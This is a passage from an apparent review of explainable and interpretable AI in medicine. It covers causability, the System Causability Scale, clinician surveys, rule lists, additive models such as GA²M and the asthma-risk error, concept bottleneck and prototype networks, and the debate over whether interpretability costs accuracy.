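For omics data, which can cover thousands of molecules in one sample, Holzinger and colleagues propose infrastructure. They complain that platforms for interpreting the data and linking them to hospital records are missing. They want a catalogue that connects every data set to the biological sample it came from, so that later researchers can find and reuse both. Doctors and researchers would then view the different sources together, for instance as glyphs, small symbols whose visual features each stand for a different measurement. They cite their own earlier work on catalogues and glyphs, but the joint platform did not exist. It would let a doctor check a prediction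 against the other evidence about the patient, but would not explain the prediction by itself.

Text matters because the written medical report is legally binding, whereas images and omics data are not. Holzinger and colleagues therefore consider it crucial to support a program's output with reasons that a person can verify. Neural language models make this difficult because they replace each word with a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers that a reader cannot interpret. However, medicine already has the Unified Medical Language System, a large map of medical terms and their relations.

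Holzinger and colleagues therefore want to combine vectors learned from text, which save people from specifying features by hand, with a readable graph of related words, and to link both to knowledge bases. The program would propose labels for terms in a document, an expert would correct them, and the program would learn from the corrections before proposing more. This should make the graph of medical concepts larger and cleaner over time.

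Holzinger and colleagues demonstrate a single output from an existing program. Given the sentence "diabetes plasma is from blood transfusions with high sugar", the program identified plasma as the material rather than the type of display screen, and it showed information about each sense that helps a reader understand the choice. This is a useful step, but a doctor reading about a diabetic patient would be unlikely to confuse the two senses. The demonstration did not include the link to medical knowledge or the expert's corrections.

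Some of this is out of date. In 2017 Holzinger and colleagues could still describe the gains from deep learning on text as rather modest. Today's language models can write fluent explanations, but these may not describe the model accurately, a problem that a later section discusses. Holzinger and colleagues wrote that none of their examples was a complete solution. They also accepted that their more explainable methods performed less well, which they saw as part of an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability. A later section disputes that claim.

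### From explainability to causability

In *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019) distinguish explainability from causability. They use explainability in a technical sense. An explainable system highlights the parts of its data and model that contributed to its accuracy in training or to a particular prediction, whether or not a person understands them. Causability is the extent to which an explanation gives an expert the required depth of causal understanding in a particular setting and for a particular purpose. It also covers how much effort the expert needs and how satisfied they are with the result. They model this measure of the quality of explanations on usability, which describes the quality of use.

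An explanation can be faithful to a model and still mislead the person reading it. Suppose a feature attribution for the pneumonia model lists asthma as taking five points off a patient's risk, and the model did subtract five points. A doctor who doesn't know that hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care may conclude that asthma protects the lungs. A colleague who does know will understand that the lower risk reflects that care. Holzinger and colleagues therefore call explainability a property of a system and causability a property of a person, though their definition of causability concerns how well an explanation and a person fit together.

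Holzinger and colleagues see two obstacles to measuring causability. The first is that the correct diagnosis in medicine is not always well defined. The second is that doctors want to know mechanisms, while most machine-learning models contain only correlations. When one doctor explains a diagnosis to another, the explanation refers to a picture of the disease that they share. To assess a program's explanation in the same way, researchers would need either a program with a causal model or a mapping from its internals to the human picture, and most programs have neither.

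The authors use a hierarchy of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to separate levels of understanding. Applied to the pneumonia patients, its levels are:

- Association, P(y | x). How likely is death (y) in a patient with asthma (x)? The records answer this directly, and the answer is misleadingly low.
- Intervention, P(y | do(x), z). How likely is death if the doctor sends the patient home (x), given that the patient has asthma (z)? The "do" marks an action taken by the doctor, as opposed to a fact found in the records.
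- Counterfactuals, P(yₓ | x′, y′). A patient went to intensive care (x′) and survived (y′). Would the same patient have died if the doctor had sent them home?

The decision to admit a patient depends on the answer to the second question, but a model trained only to predict deaths from past records answers the first. Even a perfect explanation of such a model would not answer the second question. Despite their name, counterfactual explanations don't answer the third, because they concern only the model's output.

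### A pathologist explains a diagnosis

To show what a good explanation looks like, Holzinger and colleagues asked an experienced pathologist to explain a diagnosis made from a liver biopsy. The diagnosis was steatohepatitis (a fatty, inflamed liver) with mild scarring in several places and the appearance of alcoholic liver disease. It ended with a question about whether the patient had a history of alcohol abuse.

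The pathologist first listed about a dozen findings that had been relevant in these slides. The biopsy contained ten portal fields, the areas where blood vessels and bile ducts run, that were good enough to assess. The tissue's overall structure was intact, and large drops of fat occupied an estimated 30% of the tissue. Near the centres of the lobules, the small units that make up the liver, some cells had swollen and contained Mallory-Denk bodies, which are clumps of damaged protein. White blood cells surrounded most of the swollen cells. There was minor scarring around the central veins.

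Then the pathologist described the general procedure. It begins with what is visible to the naked eye, such as the number and size of the specimens and the quality of the staining. At low magnification, the pathologist checks the architecture and counts the assessable portal fields, ideally 10 to 15 per slide. At higher magnification, the pathologist assesses several dozen features, each with a set of possible values. For example, the plate of cells that borders a portal field can be preserved, partially destroyed, mostly destroyed or absent. Holzinger and colleagues call the first account post hoc and the second ante-hoc. In this report's terms, they are closer to a local and a global explanation.

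Comparing the two accounts shows more than the dozen findings do alone. Ten portal fields is just within the ideal range, so the sample was adequate. Several normal findings, such as the intact architecture, count against more advanced disease. A heat map can highlight swollen cells, but there is no obvious way for it to show that the pathologist looked for cirrhosis and did not find it. The answer to the closing question about alcohol would settle the matter, but it is not in the image.

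Even so, the pathologist's explanation is incomplete. According to Holzinger and colleagues, all the features contribute to the diagnosis with different weights and through causal relations that an expert learns through training and experience. Neither account states the weights. Another pathologist can follow the reasoning because they have had similar training. Holzinger and colleagues say they mean this kind of explanation between peers, not the kind used in teaching or scientific theory.

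The exercise involved no AI system. Holzinger and colleagues propose to build on it by recording where experts look while they make a diagnosis, and by writing down the experts' reasoning as a formal causal model that researchers could then map onto a neural network. The example shows how much such a model would have to contain for a single organ.

### The System Causability Scale

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, offer a quick way to measure causability. They adapted the System Usability Scale, a ten-statement questionnaire that John Brooke devised in 1986 and that researchers still use for all kinds of products. In the new scale, the user also rates ten statements, each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50.

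As an illustration, one doctor from the Ottawa Hospital rated the Framingham Risk Tool, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from seven inputs, including age, cholesterol, smoking and blood pressure.

| Statement (paraphrased) | Doctor's rating |
|---|---|
| The data included all known relevant causal factors in enough detail | 3 |
| I understood the explanations in the context of my work | 5 |
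| I could change the level of detail on demand | 5 |
| I needed no support to understand the explanations | 5 |
| The explanations helped me to understand causality | 5 |
| I could use the explanations with what I already know | 3 |
| I found no inconsistencies between explanations | 5 |
| Most people would learn to understand the explanations very quickly | 3 |
| I needed no further references, such as guidelines | 4 |
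| I received the explanations in a timely and efficient way | 5 |

The ratings add up to 43, which gives a score of 0.86. The score is hard to interpret. The lowest possible score is 0.2 and neutral answers throughout give 0.6, but with one doctor and one tool, there is no other result to compare it with. The Framingham tool is also not the kind of opaque model that made explanations necessary. Holzinger and colleagues present the exercise only as an illustration and say that a proper evaluation was under way. They also warn that the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" may not equal the other steps, in which case adding the ratings is questionable.

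Another problem is that every statement in the new scale is favourable, so a person who agrees with everything would give the system a perfect 1. Brooke's questionnaire avoids this by alternating favourable and unfavourable statements.

More importantly, the scale measures what users believe about their understanding. By definition, causability requires an explanation to achieve a level of causal understanding, but the fifth statement only measures whether users found that the explanation helped. The Ottawa doctor gave this statement the top rating for a tool that predicts risk from associations, and probably knew the causes from medical training. In Gunning and Aha's scheme, the scale measures the first step, satisfaction, but doesn't test the doctor's mental model.

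### What clinicians say they need

Most clinicians say they want explanations when researchers ask them. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians, of whom 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis and 64% strongly agreed. But such a statement is easy to agree with, and it is more informative to ask clinicians how explanations compare with other factors. Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, in *Towards HCXAI*, interviewed six healthcare professionals and gave a questionnaire to 41. Clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as factors in trust, although the professionals still consistently demanded explanations as a tool for their own use. MYCIN's history also indicates that explanations are not enough. It could explain itself but never entered routine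 clinical use, perhaps, as Holzinger and colleagues suggest, because it was a stand-alone system whose rules took so much effort to maintain.

The idea of explanations on demand has more support. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* reports interviews with 14 clinicians in Australian critical care, six of whom said the need for an explanation depends on how complex the patient's condition or the decision is. One nurse saw less need for a complex explanation for a prediction of when a patient will move to another bed than for a diagnosis of pneumonia, which staff might confuse with chronic lung disease. Two clinicians considered experience relevant, and a senior nurse thought junior staff need explanations more. Jung and colleagues (2026), who studied explanation interfaces for intensive care, likewise recommend layers of explanation that differ by role. However, explanations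 on demand require the doctor to know when to ask, and a doctor who wrongly agrees with a predicted risk of 3% has no reason to open the explanation.

Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Their findings depart from the 2017 requirement on what an explanation should contain. The experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians cared less about technical transparency than about how to use an output, whether it was relevant to the case and how it fitted into their existing work. For the pneumonia patient, that might mean knowing at what risk the hospital normally admits people and whether the 30% still applies after a day of antibiotics, neither of which a clinician can learn by retracing the computation.

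The Dutch clinicians also developed their own expertise by trying systems out in practice, much as DARPA's psychologists thought users would have to. They largely left trust and accountability to their institutions, but reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors. That is difficult for clinicians because, as Mansi and Riedl (2025) write in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, they both are and feel responsible for what happens to patients. Mingels and Penders had only 16 interviews from one country, collected for a different purpose, so their findings are better evidence of what some clinicians need than of how common those needs are. They also stress that the needs vary with role and context.

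Some of what clinicians ask for could do harm. In the Australian interviews, seven of the 14 clinicians wanted explanations that fit their own mental model. A senior doctor in neonatal care preferred one method's explanation to another's because "it fits with my ground truth". But such an explanation may have low fidelity, and its agreement with the clinician's view would still raise its score on the sixth statement of the causability scale. However, four of the clinicians said that a plausible explanation could either reinforce or challenge their view.

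In a survey by Wagner and Schlippe, physicians rated a box drawn around the suspicious area, combined with a written report, above the other explanations for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. Yet across all the methods tested, 50% of the participants trusted false diagnoses. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer* uses the term "white box paradox" for unwarranted trust created by persuasive explanations. Preference studies can't show how often this happens, because they record which explanations people like.

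The papers also differ on which explanations people like, though they may be addressing different questions. In *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care (2026)*, the favourite display for decisions about intubation was a heat map that combined the patient's changing measurements with each measurement's contribution to the prediction. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* says that research has not yet established which types of explanation clinicians value most.

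This work largely leaves out patients, and the peer-to-peer explanation that Holzinger's group has in mind assumes a medical education. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, a news report, describes a study that used clinical scenarios to compare physicians with people standing in for patients. Both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, which supports Holzinger's emphasis on causes, but the stand-ins reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual reasoning.

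An experiment with 118 participants also favoured counterfactuals. Participants saw either artificially generated counterfactual images or one of two kinds of saliency map, and the counterfactuals did better on every measure, including trust and satisfaction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* rates this experiment as the strongest evidence for explanations by example. The appeal of counterfactuals to patients is easy to understand, because "what would have to be different?" is close to "what can I do?". As in the urea example, however, the model's output can answer only the first question.

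## Models that can be read directly

Some interpretable models are so simple that doctors calculate them by hand, while others are long enough to need a computer. For X-rays and scans, researchers have built neural networks with an intermediate stage that people can read.

### Scores and sparse linear models

The simplest interpretable model is a point score. CURB-65, which predicts deaths from pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, high urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. CHADS₂ estimates the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke or a similar event (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015, *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*).

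The designers of such scores chose the features and points at least partly by rules of thumb, which can go wrong. For example, an extended version of CHADS₂ adds three risk factors. In the study that calibrated it, the estimated stroke risk was 9.6% for patients with 7 points but 6.7% for those with 8. Letham and colleagues suspect that adding up points is a poor model of stroke risk, though chance could also explain the drop if few patients scored that high.

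Logistic regression learns the weights from patient records:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the risk and p / (1 − p) is the odds, so a 20% risk means odds of 1 to 4. The left-hand side is the log-odds, and each unit of a feature x₁ adds b₁ to it, whatever the patient's other features are. Training picks the weights that make the recorded deaths and survivals most probable.

With thousands of features, almost all of them get some weight, and nobody can read the result. A sparse linear model avoids this with a penalty. Training then minimises

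error + λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + …)

where λ sets how much each unit of weight costs. A feature that doesn't reduce the error by more than its weight costs gets a weight of exactly zero and drops out of the model. The person who sets λ therefore decides roughly how long the model will be.

### Trees and rule lists

A linear model cannot represent a risk that applies only to patients with two conditions together, unless someone adds that combination as a feature. A decision tree can represent it without the added feature, because the answers to earlier questions determine which question comes next.

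The training algorithm grows the tree from the top. At each point it tries every available yes-or-no question and keeps the one that best separates the patients who died from those who survived. Di Martino and Delmastro (2022), in *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, name the Gini index as the usual measure. For two outcomes it equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the group who died, so it is zero if everyone in the group had the same outcome. If 110 of 1,000 patients died, the index for the whole group is 0.196. If 75 of the 300 patients with high urea died, and 35 of the other 700, the two groups have indices of 0.375 and 0.095, and the average, weighted by size, is 0.179. If no other question gives a lower average, the urea question goes at the top of the tree.

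This procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the best question at each step and never goes back. A question that looks slightly worse at one step might have led to a better tree. Letham and colleagues demonstrate this using finished games of noughts and crosses, where a program has to tell whether X has won. There are exactly eight ways to win, so a perfect tree exists, but two standard tree algorithms got only 94% and 90% of the games right. Trees are also known for changing completely after small changes to the training data, which is a problem if doctors have just learned to trust the earlier tree.

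Letham and colleagues use a rule list instead, a single chain of "if … otherwise if …" statements. Their method, Bayesian Rule Lists, searches over whole lists:

1. It collects every condition, or pair of conditions, that holds for at least 10% of the patients. For the stroke data this left about 2,200 candidates.
2. It starts with a random list and repeatedly proposes a small change, which adds a rule, removes one or moves one to another place.
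3. It scores each proposed list by p(records | list) × p(list). The first factor rewards a good fit to the records. The other factor favours short lists of simple rules, and the researchers set it to expect about three rules with one condition each.
4. It tends to accept changes that raise the score, but sometimes accepts a worse list so that the search doesn't get stuck. After 50,000 steps or more, it picks a probable list of typical length from those it has visited.

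On noughts and crosses this search found all eight winning patterns and made no errors. For stroke, the researchers used insurance records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, of whom 1,786 (14%) had a stroke within a year of the diagnosis. The records covered 4,146 drugs and conditions, as well as age and sex. One of the resulting lists is short enough to give in full:

| Condition | Risk of stroke within a year |
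|---|---|
| If over 60 and paralysed on one side | 58.9% |
| otherwise, if an earlier stroke or similar disorder | 47.8% |
| otherwise, if an earlier "mini-stroke" | 23.8% |
| otherwise, if a narrowed or blocked neck artery | 15.8% |
| otherwise, if over 60 with an altered state of consciousness | 16.0% |
| otherwise, if 70 or younger | 4.6% |
| otherwise | 8.7% |

The percentages are essentially the share of patients on each line who had a stroke. Because the lines are read in order, the 8.7% in the last line is the risk for people over 70 to whom none of the earlier lines applied, which is much lower than the risk for people over 70 in general.

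The rule lists reached an average AUC of 0.756, against 0.721 for CHADS₂, 0.677 for its extended version and 0.704 for both tree algorithms. The comparison with the scores somewhat favours the lists, because their training and test patients came from the same database, while CHADS₂ was developed on other patients. A random forest, an opaque model that averages many trees, reached 0.774. Sparse logistic regression reached 0.767, but Letham and colleagues do not count it among the interpretable methods. Averaging over all the thousands of lists that the search had visited raised the AUC to 0.775, level with the random forest, but produced a model that nobody can read.

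### Additive models

A rule list treats everyone on the same line alike, so a patient of 71 and one of 95 may get the same risk. A generalized additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the heights of the curves. Caruana and colleagues used a version called GA²M, which also includes some pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, here the probability of death, and g converts it to log-odds. The constant b₀ is the intercept. Each fᵢ is a curve for one feature, which a doctor can view as a graph, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. If every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms, the model is ordinary logistic regression.

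Training builds each feature's curve from many very small decision trees that use only that feature. It adds the trees one at a time, fitting each to the error left by the earlier ones. When the single-feature curves are finished, the algorithm ranks all possible pairs of features by how much of the remaining error they would explain, and it keeps as many as improve predictions on patients it did not train on. For pneumonia, it kept 10 of the 1,035 pairs and added them to the 46 single-feature curves, for a total of 56 terms. Caruana and colleagues repeated the fitting on 100 random resamples of the records and averaged the results. The spread between the repetitions shows how far to trust each part of a curve.

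An invented example shows how a doctor would read such a model. An elderly patient has high urea and a history of asthma:

| Term | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Intercept | −3.0 |
| Age | +0.9 |
| High urea | +0.8 |
| Asthma | −0.4 |
| Total | −1.7 |

The risk is 1 / (1 + e^1.7), or about 15%. The doctor can see that age and urea raised the risk and that asthma lowered it, which looks wrong. If the hospital changes the asthma term to +0.3 and leaves the other terms as they are, the total becomes −1.0 and the risk about 27%.

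### The asthma term in the real records

Caruana and colleagues fitted a GA²M to the pneumonia records from the 1990s project and found that it wrongly scored asthma as protective, as the rule-learning program had two decades earlier. It did so because most asthmatics in the records had received intensive care.

In the GA²M, the fault lies in one of 56 graphs. Caruana and colleagues describe two repairs, deleting the asthma term or redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting a term does not raise or lower the predictions overall, because training shifts every graph so that its average over all patients is zero.

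However, the hospital can't learn the right value from its records, because they contain few asthmatics who went without intensive care, so an expert has to supply it. The usual accuracy test can't confirm the repair either. The asthmatics among the test patients received the same intensive care, so a model that wrongly scores asthma as protective will predict their survival better than a corrected one. This supports Caruana's (2017) argument, made in a lecture, that an imaginary model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, would be unsafe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

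The other graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may get earlier or more aggressive care, but nobody has confirmed this. The 1990s team had not noticed either pattern, but they had feared that their neural networks contained dangerous patterns besides asthma, and these two findings make that fear more plausible.

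The odd shape of the heart rate graph led the researchers to discover that the records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Someone had entered a zero for every patient whose heart rate was normal or unmeasured, 91% of the total.

The readable model did not lose accuracy on this task. Caruana and colleagues also tested it on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The AUCs were:

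| Model | Readable | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model without pairs | yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA²M | yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | no | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | no | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The differences for pneumonia are all under 0.02. The table also doesn't include neural networks, which the 1990s project had rejected. Those networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, which would put them roughly level with the GA²M.

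Some of the GA²M's advantage over logistic regression comes from the shape of its curves. Medical experts in the 1990s had divided age into ten ranges for the older models. The GA²M's curve for age is flat up to 50, rises slowly to 66 and then steeply to about 90. When Caruana and colleagues gave the GA²M the experts' ranges instead of the exact measurements, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

### Readable stages in image models

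Additive models work for patient records because each feature already means something to a doctor. A single pixel of a chest X-ray doesn't, so a separate curve for each one would be useless. Two model designs for images add a stage that doctors can read.

A concept bottleneck model first estimates which findings are present in the image and then makes the diagnosis from the findings alone. In symbols, ŷ = f(g(x)), where x is the image, g(x) is a list of probabilities for the findings and f is a model simple enough to read. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, built one in four steps:

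1. A radiologist settled on 11 concepts, such as consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), an enlarged heart or a mass.
2. A program searched the written reports of 40,083 X-rays for phrases that radiologists had chosen, and recorded which concepts each report mentioned. It derived the diagnoses, including pneumonia and heart failure, in the same way.
3. A neural network learned to estimate the probability of each concept from the image.
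4. A readable model, XpertCausal, turned the 11 probabilities into probabilities for the diagnoses.

The last step works backwards from disease to finding. The radiologist filled in a table of which diseases can produce which findings, and how strongly. Consolidation, for example, has a strong link to pneumonia and no link to the other diagnoses. If several diseases can produce a finding c, its probability is

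P(c) = 1 − (1 − λ)(1 − η₁)(1 − η₂)…

with one η for each disease the patient has. An η is the chance that the disease produces the finding, and λ is the chance that the finding appears for some other reason. Suppose that pneumonia produces opacities with a probability of 0.4 and heart failure with 0.3, and that λ is 0.05. A patient with both diseases then has opacities with a probability of 1 − 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.60. The program calculates how well each possible combination of diseases would account for the findings, and uses Bayes' rule to convert this into probabilities for the diseases.

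XpertCausal reached an average AUC of 0.797. A decision tree that used the same concepts reached 0.736, and a version of XpertCausal that learned its own links between diseases and findings reached 0.763, so the radiologist's table helped. A network of the same type that went straight from the image to the diagnosis reached 0.683. That is a weak baseline, and the labels for the findings and the diagnoses came from the same reports, so the result doesn't show that the design would beat the best opaque models. De Santis, one of the developers of another concept bottleneck method, told MIT News in 2026 that black-box models still outperform theirs.

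A doctor can correct the model's findings. If the model reports consolidation where the doctor sees only a shadow from a rib, the doctor can set that concept to zero, and the diagnosis changes accordingly. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, counts this as a key advantage. But according to *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025), such corrections often require specialist knowledge and don't reliably improve results on images that differ from the training data. The network that finds the concepts also remains opaque, so the doctor can check whether there is consolidation but can't see why the network reported it.

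Labels are the main practical obstacle, since someone has to record the findings for every training image. Rafferty and colleagues avoided this by searching reports. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (Ma and Gilhuijs, 2026) uses findings for only some of the patients and adds clinical knowledge of which findings go with which diagnosis. The paper also tested general models that link images with language, but these could not reliably identify fine tumour features without further training.

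A prototype network explains a diagnosis by comparison with earlier images. The best-known design is ProtoPNet, which *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes step by step:

1. A neural network converts the image into a grid of vectors, each describing one small region.
2. During training, the network also learns a set of prototypes. These are vectors of the same kind, and each is meant to capture a pattern that recurs in the training images.
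3. For a new image, the program measures the distance between every prototype and every region. A small distance means high similarity, and the program keeps only the best match for each prototype.
4. The score for each diagnosis is a weighted sum of these similarities.

A radiologist can then see that a region of the new scan resembles a patch from an earlier patient's tumour, and how much the resemblance added to the score. *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (2026) applies the idea to patient records, with combinations of features in place of image patches.

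*An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning* applies ProtoPNet to breast tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a stack of X-ray slices. A detector finds suspicious areas, and ProtoPNet, the readable part of the system, classifies them as benign or malignant. After accounting for radiologists' corrections, the researchers reported that the detector found 80% of the abnormalities and that 58% of the areas it marked were real ones. They did not measure ProtoPNet's classifications with these figures. Two radiologists rated five prototypes of each class and generally found the benign ones more clinically acceptable than the malignant ones, which is worrying in a cancer test.

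The weak point of the design is that the network may measure resemblance by different features than a radiologist uses. The program compares vectors, so it may match two patches by their contrast or graininess when the radiologist is comparing their outlines. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users of a related network often encounter prototypes that mix several concepts.

Clear prototypes can also mislead. *Proto-Caps* describes a study in which six radiologists assessed lung nodules with a model that scores attributes such as shape and shows matching examples. The explanations improved their diagnoses when the model was right, but made a wrong diagnosis more likely when it was wrong.

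### Where reading goes wrong

A readable model can grow too large to read. The model for predicting returns to hospital had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues looked at three patients and the six terms that raised each one's risk the most, instead of going through every term. One patient had received several cancer and immune-suppressing drugs, and six drug terms together added 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of a return by more than four. A doctor can follow an explanation like this. But the case for a readable pneumonia model was that someone could inspect every term before the hospital used it, and among 4,000 graphs an error like the asthma term could go unnoticed until it affected a patient. Sorting the terms by importance helps, although a term that matters little on average may matter a great deal for a small group of patients.

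Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Urea and creatinine both rise when the kidneys fail. If each were high exactly when the other was, a model that adds 0.8 for high urea and nothing for high creatinine would make the same predictions as one that adds 0.4 for each, or one that adds 1.2 for urea and subtracts 0.4 for creatinine. In the last model, high creatinine would appear to protect patients. Real measurements are never perfectly correlated, but when they come close, small chance variations in the data determine how the model divides the effect between them. Caruana and colleagues warn that retraining the model with a feature added or removed would change the graphs of other features correlated with it.

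Correlation between features also makes a model harder to repair. The 46 pneumonia features include wheezing and chronic lung disease, both common in asthmatics. If a hospital removes asthma from the records and retrains, the new model may use wheezing instead to predict a lower risk for the same patients. Editing the asthma term in the trained model avoids that, but doesn't remove any part of the effect already included in other terms.

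Concept bottlenecks can fail because of leakage, where the concept scores carry information other than the concepts. The model passes on a probability such as 0.62, and small differences in these probabilities can encode information about, say, the scanner or the patient's age. Training that rewards accurate diagnoses as well as accurate concepts encourages the network to use this extra information. A doctor who reads "consolidation, 0.62" cannot see what other information in the score affected the diagnosis.

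The chest X-ray model in *Leveraging Expert Input for Robust and Explainable AI-Assisted Lung Cancer Detection* (2024) diagnosed about as well as an opaque network, but its top-scoring concept accounted for only 27.3% of the concepts present. This measure is harsh, because a single concept can't cover an X-ray that shows several. Still, a model that diagnoses well but identifies findings poorly may be relying on something other than those findings.

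Some designers openly let the classifier use the extra information. *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* (Ali, Iftikhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that estimates eight attributes radiologists use, such as spiky edges and calcification, but also gives its final classifier other features of the scan in case the attributes miss something. Its designers accept that the attributes therefore do not fully explain the decision. The model's AUC was 0.944 on patients from the collection it was trained on and 0.787 on a different collection, so the attributes did not prevent a large drop on unfamiliar scans.

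The names of the concepts can also be wrong. *AnyBottle* (2026) trains a bottleneck to imitate an opaque model and has an automated agent name the concepts. The paper recommends that people check the names before anyone uses them for important decisions. It also warns that if the opaque model relies on a misleading shortcut, a faithful bottleneck may reproduce the shortcut without exposing it.

People can easily mistake a model's coefficients for causes, even when the model is short and its terms are accurate. In the pneumonia records, a zero for urea usually means that nobody ordered the test or that staff assumed the result was normal, and the GA²M predicts a lower risk for these patients. Doctors probably skip the test for patients who look healthy, so the term is useful for prediction even though skipping the test doesn't reduce a patient's risk. The age curve has a small jump at 67,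 which Caruana and colleagues suggest might be due to retirement and changes in health insurance, or might be an accident of the data. The asthma term was easy to catch because it contradicted what doctors know. A term that fits a doctor's beliefs may reflect past treatment just as much, but the doctor would have no reason to question it from the graph alone.

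## Whether interpretability costs accuracy

Throughout its explainable AI programme, DARPA illustrated the problem with the same figure, which plots models' performance against their explainability. It places deep learning at high performance and low explainability, decision trees at the opposite corner, and random forests and Bayesian networks somewhere in between. If the figure is right, a hospital that wants a readable model for its pneumonia patients has to accept more wrong predictions.

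But the figure plots no data. Gunning and Aha call it "notional", and so do Gunning and colleagues in *Science Robotics*. Gunning and Aha write only that there "seems to be" an inherent tension between performance and explainability, and Gunning and colleagues only that there "may be" an inherent conflict. Turek still used the figure in 2021, with a note that the techniques were those of about 2016.

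Holzinger and colleagues were less cautious in their 2017 paper on medicine, which states that accuracy and explainability are inherently in tension. They write that the best-performing methods, such as deep learning, are often the least transparent, and that methods with clear explanations, such as decision trees, are less accurate. Two pages later they praise Caruana's additive models for being about as accurate as the best unintelligible methods, which doesn't fit the earlier claim very well. They cite one source for the tension, Bologna and Hayashi's *Characterization of Symbolic Rules Embedded in Deep DIMLP Networks* (2017).

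### What the cited source found

Bologna and Hayashi worked with a special type of neural network from which a program can extract if-then rules. They trained such networks on several tasks and compared their accuracy on test cases with that of the extracted rules:

| Task | Networks | Extracted rules | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid disease | 99.21% | 99.50% | 5 |
| Breast cancer, benign or malignant | 97.1% | 96.5% | about 12 |
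| Handwritten digit, 5 or 8 | 99.54% | 96.06% | about 879 |

The rules were slightly more accurate than the networks for thyroid disease and slightly less accurate for breast cancer. They were clearly less accurate only for the digits, where the deep network got about 9 of 1,866 test images wrong and its rules about 74. There were 879 of these rules, each combining seven or eight conditions on the brightness of single pixels, so they were hardly readable either. The source therefore gives much stronger evidence of an inherent tension between accuracy and interpretability for images than for tables of medical measurements.

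Even the result for images probably overstates the loss. Bologna and Hayashi extracted rules from a group of simpler networks that reached 98.24% accuracy on the same digits, although this still took about 262 rules. Because all these rules imitate a network, the experiment measures how well rules can copy what a network has learned. It gives little evidence of how accurate rules learned directly from the data could be.

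Bologna and Hayashi describe a trade-off between accuracy and comprehensibility, but it is between longer and shorter sets of rules. When they trained the deep network on only 1,000 digits, the number of rules fell by a factor of 13 and the rules' accuracy dropped to 93.68%.

### The best possible model and the best available one

It helps to separate two questions that the figure runs together. Let F be all the models a hospital could use, and G the interpretable ones among them. L(f) is the share of new patients for whom model f makes the wrong prediction. Let f\* be the model in F with the lowest error, and g\* the model in G with the lowest error. Every model in G is also in F, so

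L(g\*) ≥ L(f\*)

The best interpretable model can be as accurate as the best model overall, but never more accurate. The same is true of the best model under any other restriction on the choice of model.

However, no hospital has f\* or g\*, because finding them would take unlimited records. It has a model f̂ that an algorithm picked from F using a few thousand patients, and a model ĝ picked from G in the same way. The difference between their errors has three parts:

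L(ĝ) − L(f̂) = [L(g\*) − L(f\*)] + [L(ĝ) − L(g\*)] − [L(f̂) − L(f\*)]

The first bracket is the accuracy lost by restricting the model to an interpretable form. The other two are the accuracy each model loses because the data are limited. This loss is usually larger for a flexible model, which has more ways to fit chance patterns in the records.

Suppose the best possible model errs on 10% of patients and the best interpretable one on 11%. After training on 5,000 patients, a flexible model might err on 14% and an interpretable one on 12%. The interpretable model is then 2 points better, even though requiring interpretability raises the lowest achievable error by 1 point. With a hundred times as many patients, the errors might be 10.5% and 11.1%, putting the flexible model ahead. The additive model's small lead over the random forest on Caruana's 14,199 pneumonia patients may likewise be due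 to limited data, and it might disappear with many more records.

### The Rashomon set

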